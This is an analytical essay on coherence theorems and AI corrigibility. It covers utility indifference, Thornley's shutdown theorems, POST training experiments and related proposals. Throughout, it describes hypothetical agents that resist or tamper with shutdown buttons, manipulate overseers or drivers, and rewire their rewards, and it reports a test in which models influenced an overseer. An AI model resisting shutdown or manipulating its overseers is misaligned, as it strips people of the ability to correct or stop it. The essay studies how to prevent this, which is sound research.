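The theorems concern *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The orange trader follows a dominated strategy, since she could have kept her fruit. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment and mathematics, credits a similar example to Omohundro. In it, a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

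In the best-known theorem of the family, from the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximize expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. *Completeness* requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. *Independence* requires that if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead. *Continuity* rules out prizes and disasters so extreme that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs everything else.

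The orange trader's preferences are intransitive. She prefers 2 apples to 5 oranges and 4 oranges to 2 apples, but presumably also prefers 5 oranges to 4. People who make the usual coherence argument generalize from cases like hers. They claim that any agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. They also claim that a sufficiently advanced AI won't do this, and conclude that it will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. They then add that such agents tend to seek power and resist shutdown.

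### Utility over what?

The trader might enjoy haggling. If an afternoon at the market is worth an orange to her, she doesn't mind what she loses by trading. Calling her incoherent assumes that she cares only about the fruit and not about how she gets it.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, made this objection in general form. For any agent, we can define a utility function U(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if the agent would take action *a* after *h*, the history of everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximizes expected utility whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can pump money out of the twitching robot, and it hardly seems to have preferences.

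Shah agreed that no one would build such a machine. But that is a fact about how people build AI, and he was objecting only to inferring goals from intelligence alone. He also expected that an AI with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can make goal-directed behavior more likely without ruling out other behavior. This is reasonable, but it replaces a proof with a tendency of unknown strength. According to AI Impacts' summary of the debate, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the pressure toward goal-directed behavior acts only on things that already have preferences, and it may be weak.

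The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more mathematical reply in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). They assumed that the agent can value only the state of the world at some final time. Suppose an agent can walk from any room of a house to any other, and all that matters is where it ends up. If always staying put is its best policy, then the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall, because an agent starting in the kitchen could have gone to the hall. The same reasoning applies to an agent starting in the hall, so the two rooms must be worth the same. This holds for every pair of rooms, so staying put is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up.

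The general theorem identifies exactly the policies that are optimal only under such complete indifference. Nobody has to offer the agent any trades, because it constantly faces choices anyway. The restriction to final states is essential, because if the agent can also value things along the way, any policy is optimal for some set of values, as Shah had said. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that coherence has real content when an agent is steering something far away in time. They called their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty, and their proof fails if the agent is unsure what state the world is in.

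A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence to have values of this restricted kind. Soares's notes contain an answer, which comes from his first proposition rather than from a theorem. If the task is to force history into a narrow band, then whatever performs it is steering towards a distant state of the world. The two propositions therefore depend on each other, since the demand for coherence has no content without the distant target.

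Ngo raised the same issue in the second Ngo and Yudkowsky log, on 14 September, by asking what a human's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky replied that one might have to do homework first, such as working out, a few dozen times, how to extract money from someone whose choices allegedly can't fit expected utility. He then described utility as the weight that a mind attaches to "paths through time". Ngo gave the example of an agent that turns down money out of honour. Yudkowsky replied that honour might help the agent navigate a path through time to a destination.

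That may be true of honour, which can bring allies and trade. But corrigibility depends heavily on whether the weights attach to paths or only to destinations. An agent that values only the destination loses something whenever its makers stop it, while one that can value the path might value having stopped when they asked. Shah later argued that accepting correction could itself be part of the goal.

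### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked an earlier step in the coherence argument. He went through the theorems cited for it and found none showing that agents risk following a dominated strategy unless they maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that only expected utility maximizers avoid dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley includes Soares's sentence about clumsiness in an appendix of statements that make this mistake.

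Thornley most doubted the completeness condition. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it to the album. For most people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utility function fits the preferences of an agent with such gaps. The function would have to assign the album the same value as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, although the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

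You can have gaps in your preferences without being exploitable. If you own the egg and somebody offers you the album for it, you may accept, since you don't prefer the egg. If he then offers you the egg back, minus a dollar, you may accept that too, and you end up a dollar down. But your preferences never forced you to accept either offer. Thornley pointed out that you can avoid the loss by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. The policy never makes you act against a preference.

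Shah objected in the comments that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can profit by trading it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley replied that this rules out cycles but not gaps in an agent's preferences, because the theorem assumes an agent that can price every switch, and such an agent has no gaps. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Shah thought that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, because the argument also needs a reason to think that the AI will have goals. He thought there were plausible reasons.

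In 2019 Wentworth wrote that agents with incomplete preferences needn't waste anything. Soares convinced him that this was wrong. After Thornley proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to make it accept shutdown, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) reported Soares's argument against such gaps.

Their example is a shared pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Strangers offer them random swaps, and they accept only if both of them like the new pizza better. Together they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can do better by signing a contract in advance, in which John agrees to let mushroom go for anchovy and David agrees to let anchovy go for pepperoni. If they make each promise binding only with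 a suitable probability, they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and their joint preferences now have fewer gaps. Wentworth and Lorell inferred that any system with such gaps has an incentive to close them until it becomes a utility maximizer. They acknowledged some unresolved problems with the argument. For example, John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the argument assumes that they expect the same offers.

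Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputed the inference. He gave a more careful version of Thornley's policy, in which the agent picks any acceptable plan that was not already worse than another such plan. He proved that an agent following it never foreseeably leaves itself worse off, even under uncertainty. He also considered whether the agent's past choices would gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that has no preference between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. Some gaps can fill in when the agent meets options it had never considered, but Petersen proved a limit on how much this can happen.

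Petersen seems to have the stronger argument, at least for a single agent. The gains in the pizza example go to John and David, who each have complete preferences. An agent that can't compare two things need not contain parts like these that would gain from a contract. Wentworth and Lorell's argument may still apply to systems whose parts have their own goals and can each veto a decision. As they suggested themselves, it may also apply where an outside process such as training adjusts the agent's preferences to improve its results.

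So the theorems support less than Soares's sentence suggests. They give good reason to expect that a capable planner won't trade in circles when it can foresee doing so. They don't show that it will have a preference in every choice, and a corrigible AI might need to lack some preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), a paper on Thornley's proposal, describes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would care how well it does in the time it has, which could make it useful, but it would have no preference about when people shut it down.

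Soares had allowed for this, since he thought a skilled enough designer could build a mind whose plans always undermine themselves in one particular way. But in his view "you don't get this for free", because generic training tends to produce coherent plans, just as it tends to produce true beliefs. No theorem about preferences can establish this, because it is a prediction about training.

### Fog, mirrors and people

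Soares then used the laser to explain why coherent plans would resist correction, though he apologized that the analogy was getting a bit strained. A beam that has to hit a small, distant target will meet fog, which scatters it, and mirrors, which send it the wrong way. A plan that works has to refocus the beam in the fog and redirect it around the mirrors. In the analogy, shutting the AI down is a kind of fog, and changing its goals is a kind of mirror. People want the plan to overcome every kind of fog and mirror except these, which Soares called "a very unnatural sort of object".

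Suppose an AI is running a laboratory that builds nanomachines. A supplier goes bankrupt, so it finds another. A storm cuts the electricity, so it starts a generator. Then its operators cut the electricity because they want the AI to stop. To the AI, this looks much like the outage from the storm, and the same generator would keep the work going. To be corrigible, the AI has to tell the two power cuts apart and treat the second as a reason to stop, even though both would keep it from reaching its target.

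Yudkowsky replied that evening, beginning with "GOOD ANALOGY". In the same reply he called corrigibility "anticonvergent / anticoherent" and contrary to powerful planning, "not just an orthogonal property". If corrigibility were merely independent of planning ability, engineers would still have to add it, but they could then make the planner stronger without making it any less corrigible. If the two work against each other, every improvement in the AI's ability to stay on target also improves its ability to get around the people who want to stop it.

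He qualified the endorsement, however, writing that the analogy conveyed the point to him but that he already knew why it was true. His evidence was the failed designs from the workshop rather than the laser analogy.

On 5 November he added an example of the supposed solutions that people outside MIRI publish. A system learns only from situations it has already been in and can't imagine new ones. Its designers leave shutdowns out of the training, so it never learns to avoid them. Yudkowsky thought this missed the problem, since it would fail for a powerful agent. But the example shows that his argument applies to systems that can foresee a shutdown, because a system that can't may still be good at its task and do nothing to prevent one.

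Soares thought that the AI of 2021 did not make laser-like plans, which he thought was one reason it hadn't destroyed the world. He had been surprised by how far GPT had got on shallow patterns, and acknowledged that he might be surprised again. But he expected a phase shift, after which AI would plan deeply enough to be dangerous, and he put almost no effort into aligning systems that came before it. On 14 September he suggested that his disagreement with Ngo might depend on whether there will be a long period of "pre-scary" AI in which people can learn what they need to know. If planning ability grows gradually instead, people could first look for signs of the conflict between capability and corrigibility in weaker systems.

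### When an operator counts as fog

A system can correct for obstacles without resisting changes to its target. A car's navigation system finds a new route whenever the driver misses a turn or the police close a road. If she types in a different address, it takes her there instead. Doing both requires no special engineering, because the address is an input that the system's search can't affect.

Now suppose the system becomes much better at predicting people, and its makers score it by how often drivers reach the address they first typed in. It might learn that drivers who see heavy traffic often give up and go home. The highest-scoring route would then be one that hides the traffic until it is too late to turn back. The system would be defending its target against the driver, because its makers fixed the target in advance and its model of the world now includes the driver, whose changes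 of mind count as failures. If they instead scored it on reaching whichever address is currently entered, it would have no reason to keep the driver to the old one, though it might have a reason to nudge her towards somewhere closer.

Soares's startup plan has the same limit. It succeeds almost every time somebody *executes* it, and it has mechanisms for dealing with competitors, but the founder can still lose interest and become a schoolteacher. To prevent that, the plan would need mechanisms for dealing with the founder too, which is a much stronger property than Soares assumed when he introduced the plan.

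His remark about humans in the loop can also be used against his argument. If an AI and its human reviewers are both parts of the plan, then the reviewers' corrections help keep it on target. Such a loop might well resist outsiders who want to stop it, while the AI inside it stops whenever a reviewer tells it to. Soares could answer that this holds only as long as the reviewers do some of the steering. If nobody can follow the AI's plans, the reviewers mostly add delays and mistakes, and an AI trying to make the loop succeed may discover that the loop does better without them.

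We can check Yudkowsky's word "anticoherent" by applying Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to the coffee robot. In the hallway, the robot can either deliver the coffee or switch itself off. It is obedient, so it switches off if somebody has pressed the button and delivers otherwise. Suppose all that matters in the end is whether the coffee arrived. The robot chooses delivery in one case and no delivery in the other, although both options were available each time. By the theorem, this can be optimal only if the robot doesn't care whether the coffee arrives. On these assumptions Yudkowsky is right, and no robot that cares only about coffee can be both obedient and coherent.

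If the final state also includes whether somebody pressed the button, however, the robot can coherently prefer delivering the coffee if nobody pressed it and switching off if somebody did. But the robot will still jam the button, or trick its owner into pressing it, unless it values these two outcomes exactly equally. If interfering has a small downside for the robot, the two values only need to be nearly equal. Coherence therefore doesn't rule out a corrigible robot, but only a narrow range of values would produce one, at least if the robot's preferences have no gaps.

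Whether an AI could stay within that range depends partly on how well an exception for its operators would fit with the rest of its thinking. Soares compared the exception to believing that 2 + 2 = 5, an error that is hard to contain because subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, which breaks the rest of arithmetic. But his maze suggests another comparison, to a map that leaves one dark corner blank and is accurate everywhere else. If operators matter only at the off switch, an exception for them might be like that blank corner. In a pivotal act, though, they would matter almost everywhere, since they supply the electricity, read the reports and decide each day whether to go on, so the exception would be more like the false sum and hard to contain.

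## Attempts to design an agent that accepts a shutdown button

Yudkowsky's confidence that corrigibility is anti-natural came largely from watching people fail to design corrigible agents. Outsiders can't check the designs from the workshop he described, but they can check those in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, which shares its title with Christiano's essay. Other researchers have since proved theorems about the same problem and proposed ways around it.

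### What the designers wanted

Soares and his co-authors set four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

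They then studied a miniature version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They didn't expect anyone to fit a real AI with a button of this kind. They chose it because switching a system off is the crudest form of correction, and simple enough to write down. The agent's utility function had to meet five requirements:

1. If somebody presses the button, the agent has a reason to shut down.
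2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It has a reason to make sure that any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

One obvious approach is to add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. The four rejected it because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They thought it was a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search was sure to fail. They compared the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

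### Two payoffs and a correction

In their model, the agent takes an action *a*, makes an observation *o* that shows whether somebody has pressed the button, and then takes a final action *b*. The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt to write down what they want, and they don't fully trust it. U_S rewards a safe shutdown. The simplest way to combine them is:

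U(*a*, *o*, *b*) = U_N(*a*, *o*, *b*) if nobody has pressed the button

U(*a*, *o*, *b*) = U_S(*a*, *o*, *b*) if somebody has

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 100 to continuing its task and 10 to shutting down, and the probability that someone presses the button is 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. If it blocks the button, it gets 100, so it would give up any amount of utility less than 45 to do so. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 150, leaving the button alone is worth 125 and a certain press is worth 150, so the agent tries to get itself switched off. If it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

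The paper proves both failures in general for cases where interfering reduces the agent's utility under U_N. If blocking the button reduces U_N by 1, the agent ends up with 99, and it will block whenever 99 is more than 50 plus half the value of shutdown, which means whenever shutdown is worth less than 98. If it can make a press certain, it will do so when shutdown is worth more than 100, since the loss under U_N no longer matters after a press. Between 98 and 100 it leaves the button alone. This range narrows as the loss from interfering gets smaller.

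A shutdown value of exactly 100 would work here, but only for as long as carrying on is worth 100. If the agent wins a lottery and carrying on becomes worth 1,000, it has a reason to block the button again. The four therefore adapted a technique of Armstrong's called *utility indifference*. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the aim, a switch should change the AI from one utility function to another, and the AI should want to keep the switch working without wanting to cause or prevent its use. The 2015 version adds a correction *f* to the value of being shut down:

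U(*a*, *o*, *b*) = U_S(*a*, *o*, *b*) + *f*(*a*) if somebody has pressed the button

*f*(*a*) = E(U_N | no press, *a*) − E(U_S | press, *a*)

E(U_N | no press, *a*) is the utility the agent expects under U_N if it takes action *a* and nobody presses the button. In the example, *f* = 100 − 10 = 90. The agent gets 100 whether or not somebody presses the button, so the probability of a press no longer matters to it. After the lottery win, *f* rises to 990, and the agent's utility is still the same in both cases.

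The agent now won't give up any utility to interfere with the button. If blocking the button uses up 1 unit, carrying on is worth 99 and the correction *f* falls to 89, so the agent gets 99 instead of 100 whether or not the button is pressed. When somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down, because *f* is already fixed by then and only U_S can still affect its choice.

### What the correction breaks

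Suppose the button also has to stop some machines, but the wire connecting it to them has come loose. If somebody presses the button now, the machines will keep running with nobody in control, an outcome to which U_S assigns −1,000. The agent can repair the wire at a loss of 1 unit of utility.

If the agent doesn't mend the wire, continuing to operate is worth 100. The correction is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so a button press is also worth 100. If it mends the wire, continuing is worth 99, the correction is 99 − 10 = 89, and a press is also worth 99. The agent therefore leaves the wire loose, because the correction fully offsets the loss from a disastrous shutdown and gives it no reason to prevent one.

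The paper illustrates this with a construction project. The agent is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button. Soares and his co-authors proved that the agent will accept any loss under U_S, however large, for any gain under U_N, however small. The loose wire is an instance of their theorem, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,010. The same would be true of a completely dead button, since the agent compares its options only by their value if nobody presses the button.

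They thought this problem would be hard to fix, because the compensation is central to how utility indifference works. They also saw that it comes from requiring the agent to behave *exactly* like a U_N maximizer until somebody presses the button, as a strict reading of the fifth requirement demands. Such a maximizer wouldn't spend 1 to repair the wire. But a working button doesn't depend on this requirement, and most designers would happily let the agent spend 1 on repairs. They didn't know how much it should be willing to spend, but they rejected "at all costs" because the agent might then waste enormous resources repeatedly checking its off switch. This failure therefore partly reflects a gap in the specification, and it isn't yet evidence that a capable mind can't look after its button.

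The correction can also give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. For example, an agent might get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so continuing to run would be worth 10. The correction makes being shut down worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

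In this way the agent can ensure that bad news always comes with a shutdown, for which it receives full compensation. It might take wild gambles and arrange to be switched off whenever they fail. If people instead tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change their minds. Utility indifference therefore removes the simpler incentives to interfere but still violates the second and third requirements. *Corrigibility* suggests that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this. Armstrong's original version avoids the problem with the machinery, but still leads agents to take bad gambles, as if they had false beliefs.

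It is also unclear what a safe shutdown would be. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

The paper doesn't prove that corrigibility is impossible. Its authors thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. They also expected that the eventual framework would look nothing like theirs. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasizes that the results follow straightforwardly from expected utility maximization and don't depend on anything unique to shutdown. A maximizer with two possible payoffs, and some influence over which one it gets, steers towards the larger. This is good evidence that coherent plans resist correction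 when they come from an expected utility maximizer, but much weaker evidence about the plans of other agents.

### Theorems for a wider class of agents

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, extended the negative results to agents that needn't maximize expected utility. He considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He assumed that:

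- its preferences are transitive, and don't depend on which other options are available;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- if it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one;
- it doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent;
- it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Thornley proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button is left unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed.

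An agent that preferred neither an earlier nor a later shutdown would be safe, but Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference between the two. Suppose the agent discovers facts for us. It can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and it always prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. That makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If the agent is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short life and 4 in a long one, it must prefer finding 5 in the long life to 3 in the short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has some reason to want an earlier or a later shutdown.

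The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. For example, a useful fact-finder should prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. Assuming it doesn't mind an idle day before a shutdown, it will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101 tomorrow. An agent with no patience would avoid this problem but be of little use. This comes closer than anything else in the 2015 paper to Yudkowsky's claim that capability itself works against corrigibility, because foresight and fine discrimination are both part of being capable.

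Thornley's main purpose, however, was to guide the search for a solution. An agent that certainly won't tamper with its button must violate at least one of his conditions, so he looked for one that a useful agent could violate safely. In 2024 he found no clear candidate. Training the agent to dislike tampering is the obvious approach, but nobody could verify that the dislike would withstand a large enough temptation or cover every method of tampering, such as threatening people, building a decoy button or asking another system for help.

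Other theorems concern the proportion of possible goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result that, for most reward functions, the best policy avoids shutdown. This is because many models represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, which closes off every other option. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied a similar argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to other states it has never seen. For any reward function that favours shutdown, you can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. An agent that cares enough about the future then prefers to stay on. With nine such states, each reward function that favours shutdown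 has nine counterparts that don't, so the probability of shutdown is at most one in ten if all are equally likely.

The "equally likely" assumption is the weak point. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that it implies an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino one. Trained systems generalize much better than that, though not perfectly. The counting theorems apply to goals drawn at random, so they support Yudkowsky's "by default" only if training resembles a random draw.

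Thorstad makes a different objection, which is that Thornley's theorem only covers what an agent would do unprompted, since nobody in the model has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but would rather drop it once told to. A request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent carries on. It also means that tampering would defy somebody, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to it.

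Thorstad rightly concludes that the theorem needs the further premise that the agent will badly misunderstand what people want or care little about it. But Yudkowsky would readily accept that premise, since he expects training to produce goals that differ from the intended ones. Thorstad also poses an easier problem than the 2015 paper did, because he only asks that an agent shut down when it would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, and he lets it encourage people to switch it off. An agent could meet his standard and still resist all correction when no such catastrophe was at stake.

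### Training agents not to mind when they stop

Thornley chose completeness as the condition to drop. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. He calls these possible lives trajectories, and the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that likes paperclips would prefer making five of them before a shutdown at noon to making four before the same shutdown. It would have no preference between either of these and making a million before a shutdown at midnight.

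Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind won't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because it never regards any length of life as completely impossible, and so every real choice is between gambles that include all the same lengths. His example gives a paperclip-maker two options. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step, then either stops, with probability 0.9, or runs for a second step and makes 2 more, with probability 0.1. If it resists, it spends the first step on resisting and makes nothing, but has a 0.9 probability of reaching the second step and making 2. An ordinary maximizer resists, since the expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for resisting.

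The POST agent compares the options separately for each length of life. In a short life, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip and resisting gives it 0. In a long life, allowing gives it 3 and resisting gives it 2. Allowing is better in both cases, and the agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it allows the shutdown.

The general proof needs a second premise, that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. If you like all the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally, you won't bribe the staff to rig it. Thornley derives *neutrality* from these premises, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make its life longer or shorter, so it won't resist shutdown when resisting would mean giving something up. Thornley argues that money pumps needn't push the agent into completing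 its preferences, because it can make a plan and stick to it.

POST challenges the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, that plans which work must be coherent, or at least the strong version in which coherence requires a preference between any two outcomes. The agent can plan to make paperclips as well as any other agent, but it has no preference about when it is shut down.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* tested the training method on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small game played on squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, whose co-authors include Thornley, extended the tests to neural networks and a language model. Their agents collect coins and can enter a square that delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same layout many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same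 length. In round *i* the reward for a coin is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of that length, *n* is the number of times it has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, and the agent has picked the long life in five of the first six rounds. In the seventh, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long life and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. Since it can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

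Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on 200 layouts not used in training. A score of 1 means an even split between two lengths. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary-reward agents, perhaps because acting randomly made them less likely to memorize the training layouts. In 1,000 test questions, the language model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times. The version with ordinary training chose the long option every time.

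Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 scenarios in which they could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer would increase expected reward but reduce the overseer's control. The ordinary models did it 91% of the time, and the POST-trained models 47%.

This is a large improvement, but 47% is not what the theory predicts. The alternative gave the model more reward for each length of life, so a neutral agent should have chosen it every time. This model took the worse option about half the time, which looks more like it has learned to choose at random between short and long lives, a behaviour Thornley expects competent agents to outgrow. The model is also small, and the team has yet to test whether POST training leads to neutrality under uncertainty. The experiments support the claim that developers can train the unusual preferences, but they don't yet show that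 these preferences make an agent accept shutdown.

The method may also have a drawback. Thorstad points out that a neutral agent in these games gives up coins by choosing the short life half the time. If the short life offers a coin worth 2 and the long life one worth 4, it collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the long life offers 100, the neutral agent averages 51 and the ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. Thornley answers that, in the wider world, a neutral agent will behave like a maximizer that thinks it can't affect its chance of shutdown, and that such an agent can still do a lot of useful work.

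### Who repairs the button?

A neutral agent has the same weakness as the 2015 design. Mending the loose wire would use some of its resources and would only make an earlier shutdown more likely or less disastrous. If the repair affects only when shutdown happens, neutrality guarantees that the agent won't make it. Thornley accepts this limitation, at least implicitly, since he aims to make agents shutdownable and sets aside the repair of safety measures and the other parts of corrigibility.

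Koen Holtman's *counterfactual planning* raises the same issue. His agent learns an accurate model of the world, but searches for the actions with the highest expected utility in a second model that the designers have deliberately altered. If the button does nothing in the altered world, the agent has no reason to block it. In the numerical example, leaving the button alone scores 100 and blocking it scores 99. The agent also has no reason to repair the button's wire unless the designers give it a separate one. Holtman denies that a coherent plan has to resist correction, because a plan can be coherent for a world in which correction makes no difference.

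Rubi Hudson argued in 2024 that this blind spot matters less than it seems. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, he calls a property anti-natural if a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly capture it, which is narrower than Yudkowsky's sense of working against capability. Of the five requirements from 2015, only the requirement that the agent not try to prevent its own shutdown is anti-natural in Hudson's sense. He compares a corrigible AI building an incorrigible one to an AI starting a nuclear war or removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, which would also be disasters but aren't considered failures of corrigibility. Hudson would prevent all of them by giving the AI a normal goal that favours small and reversible effects.

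This works in the numerical example. If U_N itself subtracts 5 points for a loose wire, leaving the wire alone is worth 95 and mending it is worth 99, so even an indifferent agent mends it. Hudson accepts that coherent plans resist shutdown, but denies that this extends to the rest of corrigibility. He takes utility indifference as a sign that the remaining problem is solvable. He still worries about the manipulation of information, how to implement it in current systems, and how exactly the values have to balance.

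His proposal depends heavily on U_N, however, and the programmers only wanted the button because they don't trust U_N. If they forget to penalize loose wires, or the agent finds a kind of damage that the penalty doesn't cover, indifference gives it no other reason to care about the damage. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. Hudson replied that the tools for specifying low-impact, reversible actions don't exist yet, and that he hoped to use them only in the short term, on the way to a fully aligned AI.

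*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that, according to its abstract, applies to any goal, not only to goals that already match human preferences. It also works when the agent knows that it exists, whereas Holtman's 2020 proposal has problems if the agent's model includes the agent itself or the shutdown signal. Cullen and colleagues describe an earlier version by Hudson, which trains agents to act as if they could refuse shutdown requests without penalty, but then to accept those requests. An agent that thinks it can always refuse without penalty has no reason to prepare its resistance in advance. If the method works for capable agents, it directly contradicts the third step of Yudkowsky's argument, since an agent could pursue its goal competently and still accept a change to that goal.

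### More than one scale of value

Aran Nayebi presents a negative result and a design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The negative result concerns an agent that maximizes a single stream of reward, discounted over time. It has a shutdown action, after which it gets 0 forever, and an action that rewires its reward to a constant more than twice the most it could normally get per step. Nayebi proves that no reward function of this kind meets all five of the 2015 requirements in every such environment. For example, if the normal maximum is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent's total discounted reward without rewiring can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but rewiring gives it more than 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18 from the next step on.

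The proof assumes that the agent values the rewired reward as highly as the real one. The agents in the 2015 paper don't, because they judge any change to their goals by their current goals, which is why they resist such changes. Nayebi's result therefore identifies a second danger, reward tampering, but doesn't show that the original conflict is unavoidable.

Nayebi's design values deference to people and access to the switch separately from the task, and ranks both above any amount of success at it. The agent therefore mends the loose wire however much output it loses by doing so, which solves the repair problem. Nayebi also proves bounds on how often the agent will violate its safety values if it has learned them imperfectly. He denies that a capable agent must be willing to trade everything against everything else. But somebody has to define deference and access to the switch correctly,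 and an agent that puts them first might spend all its time on them, as the 2015 authors feared.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. "Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another. Every act in the model comes with an instruction to shut down or not, and preferences about the task must be independent of preferences about shutdown. But the AI's objective is to satisfy human preferences, so the model assumes much of what Yudkowsky doubts anyone can build. The off-switch results for CIRL, in which an AI learns a human's goals from the human's behaviour, have the same limitation.

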